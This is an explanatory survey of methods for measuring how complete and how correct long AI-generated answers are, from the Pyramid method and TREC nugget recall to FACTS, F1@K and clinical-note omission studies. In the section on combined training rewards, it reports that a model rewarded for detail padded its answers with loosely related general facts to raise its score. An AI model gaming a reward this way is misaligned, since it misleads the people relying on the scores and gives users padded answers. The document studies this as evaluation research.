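Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4, four of weight 3, and others below. A summary with four units gets the highest possible total, 14, if it contains both units of weight 4 and any two of weight 3. There are six ways to choose those two, so six different summaries would get a perfect score. Allowing for this variety is the method's main advantage over a single reference summary. A summary with units of weight 4, 3 and 1 and one unit that isn't in the pyramid scores 8/14, or 0.57.

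Because Max depends on the length of the summary being graded, P doesn't penalise brevity. A summary with only one unit, of weight 4, would score 4/4. P therefore measures how well a writer chose what to include in the space available. It measures completeness only if the summaries are all about the same length, as in these tests, where each was about 100 words.

Nenkova and Passonneau also tested how many human summaries the method needs. They collected ten for each of three sets of articles and treated scores from nine-summary pyramids as correct. When a pyramid was made from only one human summary, the score it gave another summary could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who had written the one used to build it. They also checked how often scores from smaller pyramids led to the wrong conclusion about a pair of summaries, by reversing their order, missing a real difference or showing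 one that wasn't there.

| Human summaries in the pyramid | Chance of misjudging a pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 6 | 6% |

Reversals, the worst kind of mistake, disappeared with four summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that stable scores require at least five, though they also called four or five a good compromise between reliability and effort.

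One summary about a crisis at Philippine Airlines shows the danger of using too few reference summaries. It scored 0.76 against the three other original summaries but 0.52 against nine. It had left out four facts, including the collapse of the airline's talks with Cathay Pacific. That fact looked minor in the pyramid built from three summaries, but most of the nine included it.

Five is a minimum for 100-word news summaries by skilled writers, and longer or more varied material may need more. Most evaluations have one reference text per question. In the consultation example, one doctor wrote the summary, so nobody can tell which of its eight items other doctors would have left out, or what they would have added.

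### How TREC graded completeness in 2025

*Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes lists of required facts as the standard way to measure the relevance of long answers. Since 2024, TREC has run a competition (track) for retrieval-augmented generation, the retrieve-then-write approach that RAGCHECKER evaluates. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2025) explain that the track's grading adapts the 2003 method, using language models for much of the assessors' work. They kept the method's division into vital and other items but replaced its scoring formula.

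*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the track's second year. Participants received 105 requests of two or three sentences each, such as one about the effects of sport on society that asked about athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment and training. Answers could be up to 400 words long and had to cite documents for their sentences.

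Several language models read the relevant documents and drafted items for the lists, and GPT-4.1 merged the drafts and removed duplicates. Each item is labeled either vital or merely helpful. For 22 of the requests, NIST assessors then edited the lists by rewriting unclear items, splitting complex ones and changing some importance labels. They also assigned each item to one of the request's subtopics.

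A grader marks each item as fully present in the answer, partly present or absent. The main score, strict vital recall, is the share of vital items that are fully present. Partly present items get no credit. The second score is the share of subtopics with at least one item fully present.

Upadhyay and colleagues show how this works with five items from the request about sport:

| Item | Importance | Subtopic | In the answer |
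|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial | Vital | Pay | Fully |
| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | Vital | Culture | Partly |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Business | Partly |
| Sports foster social cohesion and community identity | Helpful | Society | Fully |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise | Helpful | Business | Absent |

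On these five items, strict vital recall is 1/3 and subtopic coverage is 2/4. Half credit for partly present items would double vital recall to 2/3.

Human graders also scored twenty of the runs. The best run fully covered an average of 39% of the vital items and 70% of the subtopics. Systems that could search a large collection and write 400 words usually included something about most parts of the request but left out most of the facts the assessors considered essential.

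When GPT-4.1 graded the same answers against the same edited lists, all 20 runs scored higher, and the best run rose from 39% to 48%. In the 2024 track, Pradeep and colleagues had instead found that models appeared stricter than the NIST assessors, so a correction based on one year's results would have made the next year's scores less accurate. In both years, the automatic scores ranked the runs in much the same order as the human ones, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how much a system leaves out.

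The track also publishes a figure called "weighted recall" that does not measure completeness. Graders check whether the document cited for each sentence supports it, and they give half credit for partial support. "Weighted precision" divides the total credit by the number of citations, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one fully supported, one partly supported and one with no citation. Weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. Both denominators come from the answer, so neither figure changes if the answer omits a required fact. In the terms used here, weighted recall is a kind of precision, because it measures the share of the answer that is supported.

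High citation recall doesn't mean that an answer is complete. Of the 20 runs that the assessors checked, "no-llm-refined" had the highest citation recall, at 0.84, but the lowest strict vital recall, which measures completeness, at 0.06. The run with the highest vital recall, 0.39, had a citation recall of only 0.36.

### Finding the items in an answer

Missed matches create false omissions, and false matches hide real ones.

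*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) illustrates how a search for names can miss a correct item or accept a wrong one. In its example, the question is about influential European film directors, and the reference answer includes Federico Fellini and Ingmar Bergman. The generated answer calls Fellini "Il Maestro", which a search for his name would miss. It also mentions a "Bergman Jr.", which a search for "Bergman" could accept as Ingmar Bergman.

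The LongRecall method first divides the answer into statements that make sense on their own. For each reference item, it selects a few statements with similar wording and uses a language model to check whether any of them, alone or together, imply the item. If none do, it selects statements with a similar meaning but different wording and repeats the check. An item that fails both rounds counts as omitted. Considering statements together helps when an answer spreads one fact over two sentences, which one-to-one matching would treat as an omission.

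Ardestani and colleagues compared LongRecall with two simpler methods on questions from three datasets. One method looked for matching text, and the other gave a model both complete lists and asked for all the matches at once. The F1 scores below measure how accurately each method identified matches. Another model provided the correct labels, and its judgements agreed closely with people's on two of the datasets.

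| Method | QAMPARI (lists) | RoMQA (long lists) | ExpertQA (paragraphs by topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| One prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

With a single prompt, the model often matched a reference item to itself and so reported that the answer covered that item. Having the same model consider a few candidates at a time avoids this error and greatly improves the results.

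The results for ExpertQA are much less encouraging, and its free-form answers are closer to the reports and summaries that people want to grade. LongRecall with Qwen found only 44% of the true matches there, so more than half of the items that the answers did cover would have looked like omissions. The types of mistakes also depend on the model. Gemini wrongly accepted a match in 28% of 150 difficult cases, often because it treated a general statement as a match for a specific one. Qwen wrongly accepted a match in only 10%, but it rejected more true matches. The same answers would therefore seem more complete with Gemini as the grader. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a recall figure always includes the grader's matching errors.

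### Lists that allow for choice and order

A plain list treats every item as required and ignores their order, which doesn't suit every question. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, there may be dozens of correct answers, and a good reply needs only a few of them. If someone asks how to make a dish, the steps have to be in the right order.

In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem with Gamut, a test from Meta. In their July 2026 abstract, they call completeness "the missing half of factuality". Gamut has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it.

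The reference for each question consists of five kinds of item, which fixed rules turn into yes-or-no checks:

| Kind of item | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | The name of the dish | One |
| Strict list | Core ingredients | One for each ingredient |
| Flexible list | Other dishes that use an ingredient | One for naming enough of them, plus extra credit for naming more |
| Process | Steps in a recipe | One for each step and at least one for the order |
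| Relationship | How one option compares with another | One for naming the other option and one for each point of comparison |

Suppose a flexible list contains seven dishes and requires at least two. Naming any two passes the main check, and seven less important checks each give credit for one of the dishes. Naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't affect the score. Two answers that name different dishes can therefore score equally well, which a list of required facts would not allow. Almost all the questions (98%) need at least one of the extra kinds of item.

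Each check belongs to one of three levels: critical, valuable or context. The score for a level is:

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

M is the number of checks the answer meets, P the number it partly meets, S the number of missing items and C the number it contradicts. The overall score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three levels.

Unlike plain recall, this formula penalizes a wrong value more than a missing one. In the consultation example, the summary matches five reference items, omits two and contradicts one. If all eight are at the same level, the score is (5 − 2)/(5 + 2 + 2), or 0.33. If the summary had left out the dose instead of getting it wrong, the score would be 5/8, or 0.63, which is the plain recall in both cases.

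Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Overall score | Items missing | Items contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 54.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o's results show why supporters of this approach don't trust error counts alone. It contradicted the second-fewest reference items of the 14 models, after Claude Opus 4.8, but left out more than half of all the reference items. Its overall score ranked eighth.

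Part of the gap arises because models fail to recognise what the photographs show. When Chen and colleagues named the object in the question, GPT-4o's score rose from 34.2% to 56.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 58.7% to 73.7%. Models still leave out a good deal when they know what the question is about, but less than their scores on questions with photographs suggest.

The ranking doesn't depend much on the grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the main results, and grading with Claude Opus 4.8 instead gave the same ranking, with every score within 1.8 points of Gemini's. However, Gemini also drafted the lists, and changing the grader can't show whether they still favour Gemini after human review.

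Some facts may be missing because the questions didn't ask for them. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested this explanation with five models that described events in motor races from data. The models' average recall was 0.60 with an ordinary prompt, but fell to 0.47 when the prompt named the main kinds of fact and asked for every fact the data could support. Only two models improved. The answers became longer without including more of the required facts. This was one narrow task, but the result suggests that asking models for complete answers doesn't ensure that they give them.

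### False statements outside the list

A length allowance limits how much an answer can say beyond the list, whether or not the extra material is true. The answer about Christopher Reeve used about 170 of its 300 characters, so adding a false sentence of 130 characters would have left its score at 0.675. Beyond the allowance, a false sentence lowers the score by the same amount as a true one of the same length.

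In the consultation example, the model's summary is about 230 characters long. If all eight reference items are vital, the five that it matches give it an allowance of 500 characters, so its precision under Voorhees's rules is 1. Checking each statement against the transcript gave a precision of 8/10. The length rule penalizes neither the wrong dose nor the invented weight loss. The wrong dose lowers recall, as an omission would, but the invented weight loss doesn't affect the score.

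This mattered less in 2003. As Lin and Demner-Fushman point out, most question-answering systems of the time copied passages from documents. The extra text was often irrelevant, but it was usually as reliable as the article it came from. Language models write their own sentences, so the extra text can also be made up.

Newer scoring rules have the same gap. In the Pyramid method, a unit that isn't in the pyramid lowers the score by the same amount whether it is true or false. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) uses nugget density, the number of reference items covered divided by the number of sentences. This measure rewards concise answers, but an invented sentence lowers it no more than a true one does.

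Gamut penalises only errors that contradict an item in its list. If an answer names an eighth dish that doesn't contain the ingredient, the score stays the same. Its contradiction figures are therefore not error rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted about seven times as many reference items as it contradicted, but omissions weren't necessarily seven times as common as errors, because nobody counted the errors in the rest of its answers.

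Supporters can reply that a completeness score doesn't have to detect every kind of failure. Pradeep and colleagues deliberately measure only recall and leave citation checking to a separate evaluation. Graders then no longer need a length rule as a substitute for measuring precision, but they still need a way to stop systems from adding every fact that might be on the list. The TREC track does this by limiting answers to 400 words.

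## One combined score or two separate results

Many evaluators measure both the correctness and the completeness of answers, but they disagree about whether to combine the two results. Some combine them because a ranking needs one number for each system and a training procedure needs one number for each answer. Others report them separately, arguing that errors and omissions have different causes and do different amounts of harm, and that graders judge one more reliably than the other.

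Nobody would need both measurements if one reliably predicted the other.

### Whether one measurement can stand in for the other

Measuring recall exactly requires a subject where the full list of relevant facts is known. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, by Juan Santillana, uses Formula 1 motor racing. Public timing data show when each driver stopped for tyres, which type they took and how much time the stop gained. For each decision in a race, a program turns the data into a list of the facts that an explanation should include. The list is complete only for the kinds of fact the program looks for, but recall of those facts can be measured exactly.

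Santillana gave six models the data for 207 test cases and asked them to explain the decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. None of the six had special training for the task.

| Model | English: precision | Recall | F1 | Portuguese: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
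| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision but the lowest recall and the lowest F1. Three other models had F1 scores within 0.02 of Grok's, so its last place is not very secure. In English, Grok had the highest F1, but this ranking is also less reliable because a content filter blocked 71 of the English cases for Grok and DeepSeek, leaving them with about two-thirds as many cases as the other models.

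Grok made 8.9 statements per answer in English and 4.3 in Portuguese. Its precision stayed almost the same, but its recall fell by nearly half, which an evaluator who measured only precision would have missed. Across all six models and three languages, precision ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 and recall from 0.42 to 0.84, so differences in F1 came mostly from recall.

Asking for every relevant fact lowered the average recall of five of these models from 0.60 to 0.47. Grok's recall fell the most, from 0.84 to 0.27, while its precision stayed at 0.88. The 0.27 figure may need checking, because Santillana warns that failed calls to the grading model can count as answers with no statements, which lowers recall. This error reversed one ranking until a rerun corrected it.

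High precision doesn't imply low recall either. Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, and in Portuguese DeepSeek had both the lowest precision (0.82) and the lowest recall (0.41). Small models that Santillana trained on the racing data reached about 0.99 precision and 0.97 recall, but they had learned to imitate templates that state the key facts, so they might do worse on other kinds of answer.

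Psychologists have studied the same two measurements in people. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, distinguish the accuracy of what a person reports from its quantity. Accuracy corresponds to precision, and quantity corresponds to recall.

In one experiment, 71 students took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, they had to answer every question, even if they were guessing. The second time, they could leave questions blank. Some students earned one shekel for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer, but only on a random sample of 15 questions. The others also earned one shekel for each correct answer but lost ten for each wrong one, and every answer they gave counted. These are the results for the students who wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list:

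| Condition | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Had to answer everything | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Could leave blanks, small penalty | 76.4% | 38.0% |
| Could leave blanks, large penalty | 88.1% | 38.5% |

The larger penalty appears not to have lowered quantity, but the students who faced it had done better on the first test. After adjusting for this and including the students who chose from a list, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 89% and lowered quantity from 45% to 39%.

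One number is enough in the first row, where people must answer every question. The number of answers then equals the number of questions, so accuracy and quantity are the same. The two can differ when people can choose what to leave out, as the writer of a long answer always can.

How much quantity people give up for accuracy also depends on how well they can tell what they know. In a second experiment, being able to leave blanks raised accuracy from 28% to 75% on ordinary questions but only from 12% to 21% on misleading ones, even though quantity fell by a similar number of percentage points on both. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore recommended supplementing the usual single scores with a plot of accuracy and quantity at every level of caution. They thought the choice between two people's memories could depend on the purpose. For a key witness in a capital trial, they might prefer someone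 who can be very accurate to someone who remembers more.

### What a combined score rewards

A combined score has to set a fixed rate of exchange between errors and omissions. In F1 the rate is easy to overlook. If every unmatched statement counts against the answer and each statement matches at most one reference item, the formula simplifies to:

F1 = 2M / (A + N)

M is the number of matches, A is the number of statements in the answer and N is the number of reference items. Now suppose a model could add one more statement, with probability p of matching an item that the answer doesn't yet cover. Adding it raises the expected score if:

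p > M / (A + N)

The threshold on the right-hand side is half the current F1. In the consultation example, it is 5/18, or 28%. To maximise F1, a model should therefore include a claim with a 30% chance of matching, even though the claim probably won't match. Treating recall as twice as important as precision lowers the threshold to 12%, and treating it as half as important raises it to 42%.

A net score is stricter. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to a system card from the AI company Anthropic, describes one for short factual questions that subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones and counts "uncertain" as zero. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who cares a lot about errors might want guessing to help only when the chance of being right is above 90%, and neither formula does that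 without different weights.

The score also depends on how items are counted. *Agents-K1* (2026), which extracts information from scientific texts, uses F1 without a reference list written in advance. A language model counts the incorrect items in the output and the critical items missing from it. Recall is the number of correct items divided by the total number of correct and missing items. In the consultation example, there are 8 correct items and 2 missing ones, so recall is 8/10, compared with 5/8 under the usual definition. The patient's job, her cough syrup and her lack of fever raise recall, even though the doctor left them out of the reference text. A long answer full of true but minor facts can therefore look nearly complete.

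### Replacing the list with a number

Most open questions have no agreed list of facts. For LongFact, a 2024 set of questions that call for long answers, Wei and colleagues used a target number, K, instead. Their measure, F1@K, combines ordinary precision with this version of recall:

recall = supported statements / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 0 if the answer has no supported statements. *FactReasoner* (2025) uses the same measure and defines K as the number of supported statements needed for full recall. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains K as the number of facts beyond which a user no longer cares about getting more.

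The choice of K can reverse a ranking. According to OpenAI, gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o. In the chart of ChatGPT answers discussed earlier, the newer model had a lower error rate but made fewer correct claims per answer. Applying the formula to the chart's averages gives a rough comparison:

| Model | F1@5 | F1@7 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The newer model is better if users want five facts, and the older one is better if they want seven. The answers alone don't show which number is right.

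Song, Kim and Iyyer set VeriScore's K separately for each kind of question, as the median number of statements extracted from all the models' answers. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but adding a few wordy models to the comparison could raise K and lower the other models' scores. Also, when an answer has exactly K statements, precision and recall both equal the number of supported statements divided by K, so recall adds no information.

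Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rejected this version of recall as "semi-arbitrary" and reported the number of supported statements instead. They also objected that recall could exceed 1, but VeriScore's published formula caps it at 1.

A more basic problem is that any supported statement counts towards K, so a biography of Mary I could reach the target with facts about her relatives and still leave out how she became queen. F1@K prevents very short answers from scoring well, but it doesn't test whether an answer is complete. Testing completeness requires a list of what the answer should include. In *Precise Information Control*, the prompt supplies the claims that the answer must include, so recall can measure how many of them appear. *Beyond Precision* builds its list from documents retrieved for the question.

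### Requiring an answer to pass both tests

Another way to combine the two measurements is to accept an answer only if it passes both. FACTS Multimodal, a Google test with about 1,500 questions about images, works this way. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes how people listed facts for each question and marked some as essential. A model then grades coverage and contradiction separately. An answer passes on coverage if it includes the essential facts, and on contradiction if nothing in it conflicts with the list, the image or common knowledge. Accuracy is the share of answers that pass both.

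Under this rule, an answer can't make up for errors by being complete, or for omissions by being accurate. In one example, a model described a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet and included all four essential facts, but it also said that the artist's signature was white and inside the mural. The signature was actually black and below the mural. The answer failed, although the signature wasn't an essential fact, and it would apparently have passed if the model hadn't mentioned the signature. Optional facts can't earn credit under this rule but can cause a failure, so the safest answer contains the essential facts and little else.

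The table shows results for all 15 models. The last two columns come from subtraction, which assumes that every figure is a share of answers, as the description implies.

| Model | Accuracy | No contradiction | Coverage | Covered but contradictory | No contradiction but incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 58.8% | 67.7% | 20.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 57.3% | 68.4% | 22.3% | 11.2% |
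| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 64.7% | 59.9% | 15.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.8% | 65.0% | 58.3% | 16.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.5% | 65.1% | 58.8% | 17.3% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.0% | 53.9% | 64.8% | 23.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1% | 62.2% | 57.3% | 17.2% | 22.1% |
| o3 | 39.9% | 55.7% | 62.2% | 22.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 51.1% | 62.1% | 22.9% | 11.9% |
| o4 mini | 34.5% | 47.6% | 59.1% | 24.6% | 13.1% |
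| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.1% | 49.2% | 54.6% | 21.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 31.1% | 42.6% | 56.0% | 24.9% | 11.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28.6% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 32.0% | 57.8% | 32.1% | 6.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17.7% | 22.0% | 50.9% | 33.2% | 4.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have similar accuracy, and the difference is within the margin of error of about 3.5 points on each figure. Among answers that fail only one test, Gemini's usually include the essential facts but contradict the reference, while GPT-5's more often leave something out. A developer would need to fix different problems in the two models, and the accuracy figure alone wouldn't reveal that.

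The rule is less clear than it seems about how complete an answer must be to pass. To compare the grader with people, Cheng and colleagues converted the percentage of essential facts covered into a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5, "to ensure most facts are covered". If the leaderboard uses the same threshold, an answer can pass on coverage while missing some essential facts.

The grader's judgments matched people's more often on contradictions than on coverage. Cheng and colleagues report a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for failures, of 78.2 for contradictions and 72.3 for coverage.

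| The model grader's verdicts, compared with people's | Coverage | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty answers that it failed | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| Share of faultless answers that it failed (false-alarm rate) | 35.8% | 17.7% |
| Share of its failures that people agreed with | 64.6% | 63.4% |

Most of the difference comes from false alarms. The grader rejected more than a third of the answers that people considered complete enough. An answer has to pass both checks, so a false alarm on either one is enough to fail it. If false alarms on the two checks were independent, only about 53% of the answers that should pass both would do so.

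However, these rates can't simply be used to correct the leaderboard. A grader that passes 64% of complete answers and fewer of the incomplete ones would pass at most 64% of any model's answers, but Gemini 3 Pro's coverage is 68.4%. The grader's pass rates must have been different on the leaderboard's answers than on the ones that people checked. The accuracy figures are therefore safer to use as a rough ranking than as estimates of how many answers are good.

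### Combined rewards in training

The case for a single score is strongest in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The procedure needs one number per answer to compare them, even if that number combines several parts.

Chen and colleagues expected that rewarding precision alone would teach a model to say less. They also worried about irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, someone asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore designed a reward with three parts:

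reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of statements in the answer, and F is the number that a fast version of VeriScore finds supported. The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ determine how much detail and preference matter. With μ = 0.1, winning the comparison raises the score as much as ten percentage points of precision would. With λ = 0.1 and a natural logarithm, going from 20 supported statements to 40 raises it by about seven points.

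They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, with different versions of the reward and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers above the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported statements | Unsupported statements | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
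| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone led the model to give more supported statements than the original did, not fewer. One possible reason is the extra 1 in the denominator of the first term, which gives an answer with a single correct statement a score of 1/2 and one with 50 correct statements a score of 50/51. But GPT-4o preferred the new answers less often than the original model's. Adding the reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported statements, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers even less often. Chen and colleagues found that the model was padding them with general facts that had little to do with the question.

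The comparison with the original model helped more than the reward for detail. For their main results, Chen and colleagues set the weight of detail to zero. The last row also shows that precision can change little while errors increase. Compared with the main model, precision fell by only about one point, but the number of unsupported statements rose from 10.8 to 17.0 because the answers were longer.

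None of these rewards measures whether the answer covers the facts a reader needs. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer by preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training. It also needs rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for length. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation, so their results depend on the same kinds of automatic grader used in training.

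A training reward has to be one number, but an evaluation of the finished model can report several. The problems in this experiment are visible because the table lists precision, statement counts and preferences separately.

### Reporting errors and omissions separately

AI companies already publish some results as two separate numbers. A chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, shows the share of incorrect claims next to the number of correct claims per answer. The share of incorrect claims was about a quarter lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, but gpt-5-main also made 13% fewer correct claims. Readers can decide whether that is a good trade-off. The number of correct claims still doesn't measure recall, because nobody checked whether they were the claims users needed.

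Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar result on short factual questions answered from memory. The model declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. A reader who saw only the net score would think that little had changed.

Clinical notes provide the most detailed evidence for separate reporting. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of 25 medical consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from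 the note. A fault was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the fault | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major faults | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major faults per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. The omission rate (3.45%) is a little more than twice the hallucination rate (1.47%), but the average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. Subtracting the omission rate from 100% also doesn't give recall, because its denominator includes everything in the transcript, even greetings and small talk that no note should contain. If only half of the transcript sentences were clinically relevant, 6.9% of the relevant ones would be missing. Combining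 the two rates in an F-measure would therefore produce a number without a clear meaning.

Asgari and colleagues found that a larger share of hallucinations than omissions were major, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of a single fault, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A hospital deciding whether to trust a note needs the number of major faults of each kind as well as the percentages.

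The experiments also support the argument that omissions and hallucinations have different causes. In one series, Asgari and colleagues had the model fill in a structured form and gradually improved the instructions, for example by telling it to include important negative findings. Omissions fell from 191 to 54 across 25 notes, while hallucinations only went from 4 to 3. Other changes affected both. When the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript first, instead of writing the note directly, hallucinations rose from 9 to 54 and omissions from 138 to 235.

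In a study of stroke treatment, too, the system with fewer hallucinations had fewer omissions. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compares a group of cooperating models with a single model. The group had lower rates of both hallucination (20.6% against 33.6%) and omission (24.5% against 38.5%). When one system is better on both, any sensible combined score will rank it higher.

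Separate results can also help a reviewer decide where to look. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, found signs that different types of error tend to occur in different parts of a summary. A doctor checking a draft could use that information, which a single score for the whole summary would not provide.

The choice of formula matters most when each system is better in one respect, as with Asgari and colleagues' two best set-ups. Over 25 notes, one produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The second is better unless one extra major hallucination is worse than ten major omissions. Most doctors could probably judge that for a particular clinic, but only if they have all four numbers.

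## When a statement absent from the reference counts as an error

Evaluators have to decide which statements are errors before they can either combine errors with omissions or report the two separately. Statements in the answer that are absent from the reference text can be contradictions, false additions, true additions or claims that nobody can check. The model's summary in the consultation example contained the first three kinds. If it had also described the patient as anxious, and the transcript recorded only her words, a grader might have no way to tell whether that was right.

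Nearly everyone counts the contradictions and false additions as errors. The disagreement is about the true additions and the statements that nobody can check.

### The strict and lenient definitions

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both positions precisely. Each definition applies to a whole answer, so a single bad statement makes the answer a hallucination.

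- **Strict:** the answer contains at least one statement that the reference text does not support.
- **Lenient:** the answer contains at least one statement that contradicts the reference text, or at least one specific, checkable statement that is false.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference text is the single word "Paris". The table extends an example that Valjakka and colleagues gave their annotators.

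| Answer | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | No error | No error |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | Error | No error |
| Paris, a city like no other | Error | No error |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | Error | Error |
| Lyon | Error | Error |
| I am not sure | No error | No error |

The strict definition counts a statement as an error unless the grader finds support for it, while the lenient one counts it as an error only if the grader finds evidence against it. The two can give very different error counts for long answers. VeriScore's annotators, for example, found 15 times as many inconclusive statements as contradicted ones, and only the strict definition counts the inconclusive ones as errors.

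The strict definition fits tasks in which the answer must stay within a source, such as summarizing a document or answering from retrieved passages. If the consultation summary added that some blood-pressure drugs cause coughs, the statement would be true, but a reader would assume that the doctor had discussed it with the patient, so the summary would misreport the consultation.

This argument works only if the grader compares the answer with the source. The doctor's eight-item summary leaves out the patient's job, which the transcript mentions. If the grader compared an answer with the summary instead, the strict definition would count a mention of the job as an error, even though it is accurate.

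The lenient definition fits open questions with short reference answers. A reference answer of "Paris" isn't meant to exclude other facts about the city. The drawback is that someone has to check whether the additions are true, and a vague or uncheckable statement is not counted as an error by default.

### How much the labels depend on the definition

To test hallucination detectors, researchers often have a model answer questions from an existing set, then use a program to label each answer by comparing it with a short reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues point to several detector studies that accepted an answer if its word overlap with the reference was above 0.3 or 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra words lower the overlap even when they add true information, so this rule resembles the strict definition.

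To see how much the definition matters, Valjakka and colleagues collected answers from three small open models to 300 questions from three public sets. One annotator labeled all 900 answers under the lenient definition, searching the web if the reference answer wasn't enough to judge a point. A second annotator labeled 300 of them and agreed on 90%. On these answers, the overlap thresholds that best matched the annotator's labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below 0.3.

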